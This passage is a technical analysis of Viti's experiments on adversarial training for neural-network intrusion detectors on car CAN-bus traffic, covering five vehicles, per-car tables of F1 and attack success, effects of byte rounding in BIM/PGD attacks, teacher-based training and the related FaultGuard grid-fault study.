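- A detector trained on both kinds of message could recognise the altered ones by their tiny identifiers and learn a separate rule for them.

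On this account, the gap between fine-tuning and the new method would come mostly from the clean messages in training and a fault in the attack. Viti corrected the fault and made other changes at the same time, so the later experiments don't show how much the fault contributed.

### A corrected version on five cars

Viti's version only has to separate malicious messages from legitimate ones. Its features are the identifier, the time since the last message with that identifier, and the eight data bytes scaled to between 0 and 1. The attacks alter only malicious messages, since an attacker has no reason to disguise legitimate ones. They change only the data bytes and round each altered byte to a whole number from 0 to 255.

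Because only malicious messages are attacked, much of the training data stays clean. The loss covers the original and four attacked copies of each malicious message, and five identical clean copies of each legitimate one. If the two classes have equal weight, clean inputs make up 60 per cent of the loss, which by itself should help the detector continue to recognise ordinary traffic.

The restrictions make the altered messages valid, but not necessarily harmful. At ε = 0.2, a byte of 100 can become any value from 49 to 151. A flooding attack would still work, because it depends on the identifier and the sending rate, which don't change. An attack that forges a particular sensor reading might fail, because the reading itself could change. Viti leaves tests on real vehicles to future work.

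Viti added two cars, a Chevrolet Impala and a Subaru Forester, from a second dataset, CAN-train-and-test. This dataset is far larger but has little variety. For each car and type of attack, it contains only four distinct malicious payloads, two for training and two for testing. A detector therefore tends to catch both test payloads, one or neither, so a small difference between detectors can produce a very large difference in score.

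The convolutional network and the LSTM take windows of 40 consecutive messages as input, while the fully connected network takes one message at a time. Training used a maximum ε of 0.2 and the same four types of attack as the original study. For the tests, Viti computed new attacks on each finished detector, using BIM and PGD with 50 steps at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, and an adapted version of DeepFool. Computing new attacks on each detector makes the white-box results easier to interpret than those of the original study.

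The table gives averages over the five cars. "Fresh" is the corrected version of adaptive online training, and "teacher" is Viti's method, which attacks a frozen detector.

| Network | Training | Clean F1 | White-box attack success (%) | Grey-box attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Standard | 0.515 | 11.5 | 86.9 |
| Fully connected | Fresh | 0.657 | 26.8 | 50.9 |
| Fully connected | Teacher | 0.601 | 23.0 | 51.2 |
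| Convolutional | Standard | 0.813 | 10.6 | 41.2 |
| Convolutional | Fresh | 0.826 | 4.6 | 26.4 |
| Convolutional | Teacher | 0.841 | 5.3 | 24.4 |
| LSTM | Standard | 0.774 | 8.1 | 23.4 |
| LSTM | Fresh | 0.864 | 4.6 | 17.4 |
| LSTM | Teacher | 0.857 | 4.5 | 20.8 |

The white-box column gives the share of detected malicious messages, or windows, that an attack on the same detector hid. The grey-box column gives the share of attacks that fooled this detector, out of those that had already fooled another detector for the same car. Some of those messages or windows would have escaped this detector unaltered, so better detection on unaltered data can lower the grey-box figure even if robustness stays the same.

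Training on fresh attacks roughly halved the average success rate of white-box attacks on the convolutional network and the LSTM, and the rate fell on all five cars for both. Most of these detectors were hard to attack even with standard training. The exceptions were mainly on the Forester, where training on fresh attacks cut the success rate against the convolutional network from 35.8 to 16.2 per cent.

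### Clean performance by car

Viti suggests that adversarial training may even improve detection on ordinary traffic, by smoothing the decision boundary. The averages support this more than the results for individual cars do. The LSTM's gain comes entirely from the Impala, where the standard LSTM raised 10,347 false alarms and the one trained on fresh attacks raised 129. F1 on that car rose from 0.396 to 0.879. Without the Impala, the LSTM's average F1 is 0.868 for standard training and 0.861 for fresh attacks.

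The fully connected network's F1 rose from 0.687 to 0.978 on the Soul because it caught far more of the attacks. On the Spark, it went from missing 1,026 malicious messages to missing none, but its false alarms rose from 2 to 1,568, or about one in every 47 legitimate messages. That rate could make the detector unusable in a car. F1 barely reflects this problem, since it fell only from 0.925 to 0.904.

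On the Impala, the standard fully connected network labelled every message legitimate, which gave it an accuracy of 98.9 per cent and an F1 of 0.

Viti reports one result for each combination of car, network and training method, without repeated runs, so differences of one or two hundredths in F1 could easily be due to chance.

### Why the fully connected network seems to get worse

The average success rate of white-box attacks against the fully connected network rose from 11.5 to 26.8 per cent after training on fresh attacks. Viti attributes this to how the averages are calculated, and the results for individual cars largely support this explanation.

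The standard network detected no attacks on the Impala, so an attacker had no detected messages to hide, and the network's average excludes that car. The network trained on fresh attacks detected about a third of the malicious messages on the Impala, but the attacks then hid 99.6 per cent of those, which raised its average. Without the Impala, the attacks hid an average of 8.6 per cent of detected messages from the network trained on fresh attacks and 11.5 per cent from the standard network.

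Leaving out the Impala solves only part of the problem, because on the other cars the attacks also start from a different set of detected messages for each network. On the Soul, the attack success rate was 2.0 per cent against the standard network and 7.3 per cent against the network trained on fresh attacks. But before the attacks, the standard network detected only 10,999 of the 20,245 malicious messages, while the other detected 19,561. After the attacks, the standard network could still detect about 10,780 and the other about 18,140.

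The same calculation for every car gives the percentage of all malicious messages that the fully connected network still detects under white-box attack. The calculation uses the average success rate over the five test attacks.

| Car | Standard | Fresh | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonata | 71.4 | 90.0 | 87.4 |
| Soul | 53.3 | 89.6 | 89.1 |
| Spark | 86.1 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| Impala | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
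| Forester | 12.2 | 12.5 | 10.4 |

By this measure, fresh attacks helped a great deal on two cars, somewhat on the Spark, and not noticeably on the Impala or the Forester. The comparison is still imperfect because the detectors have different false alarm rates, and the improvement on the Spark came with those 1,568 false alarms.

The teacher method's high average instead comes mostly from the Forester, where attacks hid 61.9 per cent of the messages that the network had detected, compared with 18.6 per cent for standard training. The teacher-trained network detected almost twice as many messages as the standard network before the attacks, and only slightly fewer after them.

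### How large the successful attacks were

Viti also recorded how much a successful white-box attack had to alter a message, and found no consistent increase after adversarial training. For the fully connected network, the average fell from 0.090 to 0.078 after training with fresh attacks. For the convolutional network it rose from 0.090 to 0.112, and for the LSTM it hardly changed. Viti concludes that training protected mainly against larger alterations and left the networks vulnerable to small ones, and suggests trying a smaller ε or more attack steps.

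These averages don't show that, because they cover only the attacks that succeeded. Suppose one attack succeeds with an alteration of 0.05 and another with 0.15. If training blocks only the second, the average falls from 0.10 to 0.05, even though the detector has become more robust. Success rates at several fixed budgets would be a better test.

Attacks that succeeded against the convolutional networks trained on fresh attacks also fooled other detectors 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 29.5 per cent for attacks on the standard networks. Fewer attacks succeeded against the networks trained on fresh attacks, and none did on the Sonata. Still, an attacker who has the training data but no access to the detector could adversarially train a substitute and use it to find attacks that transfer well. A test that uses only ordinary substitutes would miss this risk.

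### Rounding inside the attack

The corrected attacks round every byte after each step, which changes how the ramp works. The following calculation uses the published settings and assumes that the step size follows the current ε. Viti does not report this result.

One level of a byte is 1/255 on the scaled range, so rounding cancels any step smaller than half a level, or 1/510. BIM and PGD take ten steps of ε/10 in training. Those steps are too small to survive rounding whenever ε is below 10/510, or about 0.0196. On a ramp from zero to 0.2, that covers the first 9.8 per cent of every epoch. With 500 batches per epoch:

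| Batch | ε | Step in levels, before rounding | Step in levels, after rounding | Largest change by BIM, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.010 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 | 0.0196 | 0.4998 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.51 | 1 | 5 |
| 250 | 0.100 | 2.55 | 3 | About 25 |
| 500 | 0.200 | 5.10 | 5 | 50 |

BIM starts from the original message, and for the first 49 batches each of its steps rounds down to zero, so it returns the message unchanged. At batch 50, each step rounds up to a whole level, and ten steps are more than enough to use the budget, so BIM can suddenly change a byte by five levels.

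The effect on training is probably small. FGSM takes its whole budget in one step, so its changes survive from about the fifth batch. PGD and RFGSM start from a random point and can still produce small changes, though PGD's would be mostly noise while the steps are too short. If the step size instead stayed at a tenth of the maximum ε throughout, BIM could use nearly all of its budget from the start.

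Rounding also makes the attacks in the tests faster. At ε = 0.1, each of the 50 steps is 0.002, or 0.51 levels, which rounds up to one. On the Soul, successful BIM attacks on the convolutional network trained on fresh attacks took 18 steps on average and altered messages by 0.069. That is close to 18 whole levels (0.071) and well above 18 steps of 0.002 (0.036). If Viti had chosen 52 steps instead of 50, each step would have been just under half a level and would have rounded to zero, so BIM at this budget would have done nothing.

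### A frozen teacher does about as well

In Viti's own method, the attacks come from a frozen teacher with the same design as the detector in training, so they are not generated against the current model. The method also appears to have no ramp, since Viti describes ε as a fixed setting and updates it only in the other method.

Training on fresh attacks and training with the teacher performed about equally well with the two larger networks. Across the five cars, fresh attacks gave the lower white-box success rate in six of the ten comparisons and the teacher in four. In the grey-box tests, each gave the lower rate in five. The average clean F1 scores differ by less than 0.02.

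Neither feature of adaptive online training therefore seems necessary for most of the benefit in these experiments. Both methods train on clean messages, leave legitimate traffic unaltered and use the same four kinds of attack, so the improvement over standard training more likely comes from what they share.

The experiments cannot show that fresh attacks and the ramp have no effect, because the two methods differ in both at once:

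| Model under attack | Constant ε | ε rising within each epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen teacher | Tested | Not tested |
| Current model | Not tested | Tested |

Generating attacks per batch might help while raising the perturbation budget does harm, or the reverse, and the two effects could cancel out. Testing each change without the other would settle this with little extra work.

Attacks on a frozen model may lose their usefulness slowly here because an attack on one message can change only eight values. If it moves each by the full ε, there are 2⁸, or 256, combinations of directions, compared with 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 picture. A detector therefore has fewer ways to become vulnerable in a direction that the teacher's attacks never covered. This applies best to the fully connected network, since the windows of 40 messages allow more combinations.

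The teacher method fails, however, when the teacher detects attacks poorly. On the Impala, the standard fully connected network detected nothing, and neither did the network it taught. The network trained on its own fresh attacks did better, but its F1 was still poor, at 0.393. Viti therefore recommends the teacher method only for networks that already work reasonably well.

### Fresh attacks without a ramp in FaultGuard

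Marchiori and Conti cite an earlier system, *FaultGuard* (Efatinasab, Marchiori, Conti and colleagues, 2024), for the "online" part of their method. *FaultGuard* studied networks that identify the type and location of faults in an electricity grid, using simulated measurements from a small grid. The researchers trained on each batch of unmodified data, then on FGSM and BIM attacks computed against the current model. They kept ε at 0.2 throughout.

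In the paper, the attacker adapts over time only in the sense that the attacks follow the model as it improves, and there is no schedule. The table gives accuracy before and after adversarial training, with attacks at ε = 0.05. CW is Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a very small alteration.

| Test | Fault type, before | Fault type, after | Fault location, before | Fault location, after |
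|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.604 | 0.618 | 0.958 | 0.965 |
| FGSM | 0.180 | 0.500 | 0.451 | 0.944 |
| BIM | 0.208 | 0.479 | 0.701 | 0.951 |
| CW | 0.138 | 0.458 | 0.423 | 0.951 |
| RFGSM | 0.125 | 0.451 | 0.381 | 0.930 |
| PGD | 0.125 | 0.444 | 0.381 | 0.930 |

Clean accuracy did not fall, even though training used attacks at the full ε from the first batch. The training attacks did not include CW, RFGSM or PGD, yet accuracy under all three rose substantially. For this task at least, fresh attacks and clean data were enough to preserve clean accuracy without a rising ε.

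The test set seems to have been small, because every accuracy in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 144, apart from rounding. If there were 144 test examples, the gains in clean accuracy amount to two extra correct answers for fault type and one for location, so it is safest to conclude that clean accuracy stayed about the same. Efatinasab and colleagues do not state whether they recomputed the attacks on the defended networks, and they did not compare their method with a fixed adversarial set.

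Generating new attacks for each batch increased training time from 1.18 to 78.9 minutes for fault type (about 67 times as long) and from 1.29 to 95 minutes for location (about 74 times as long). Efatinasab and colleagues consider this acceptable because an operator trains the network only once, before installing it.
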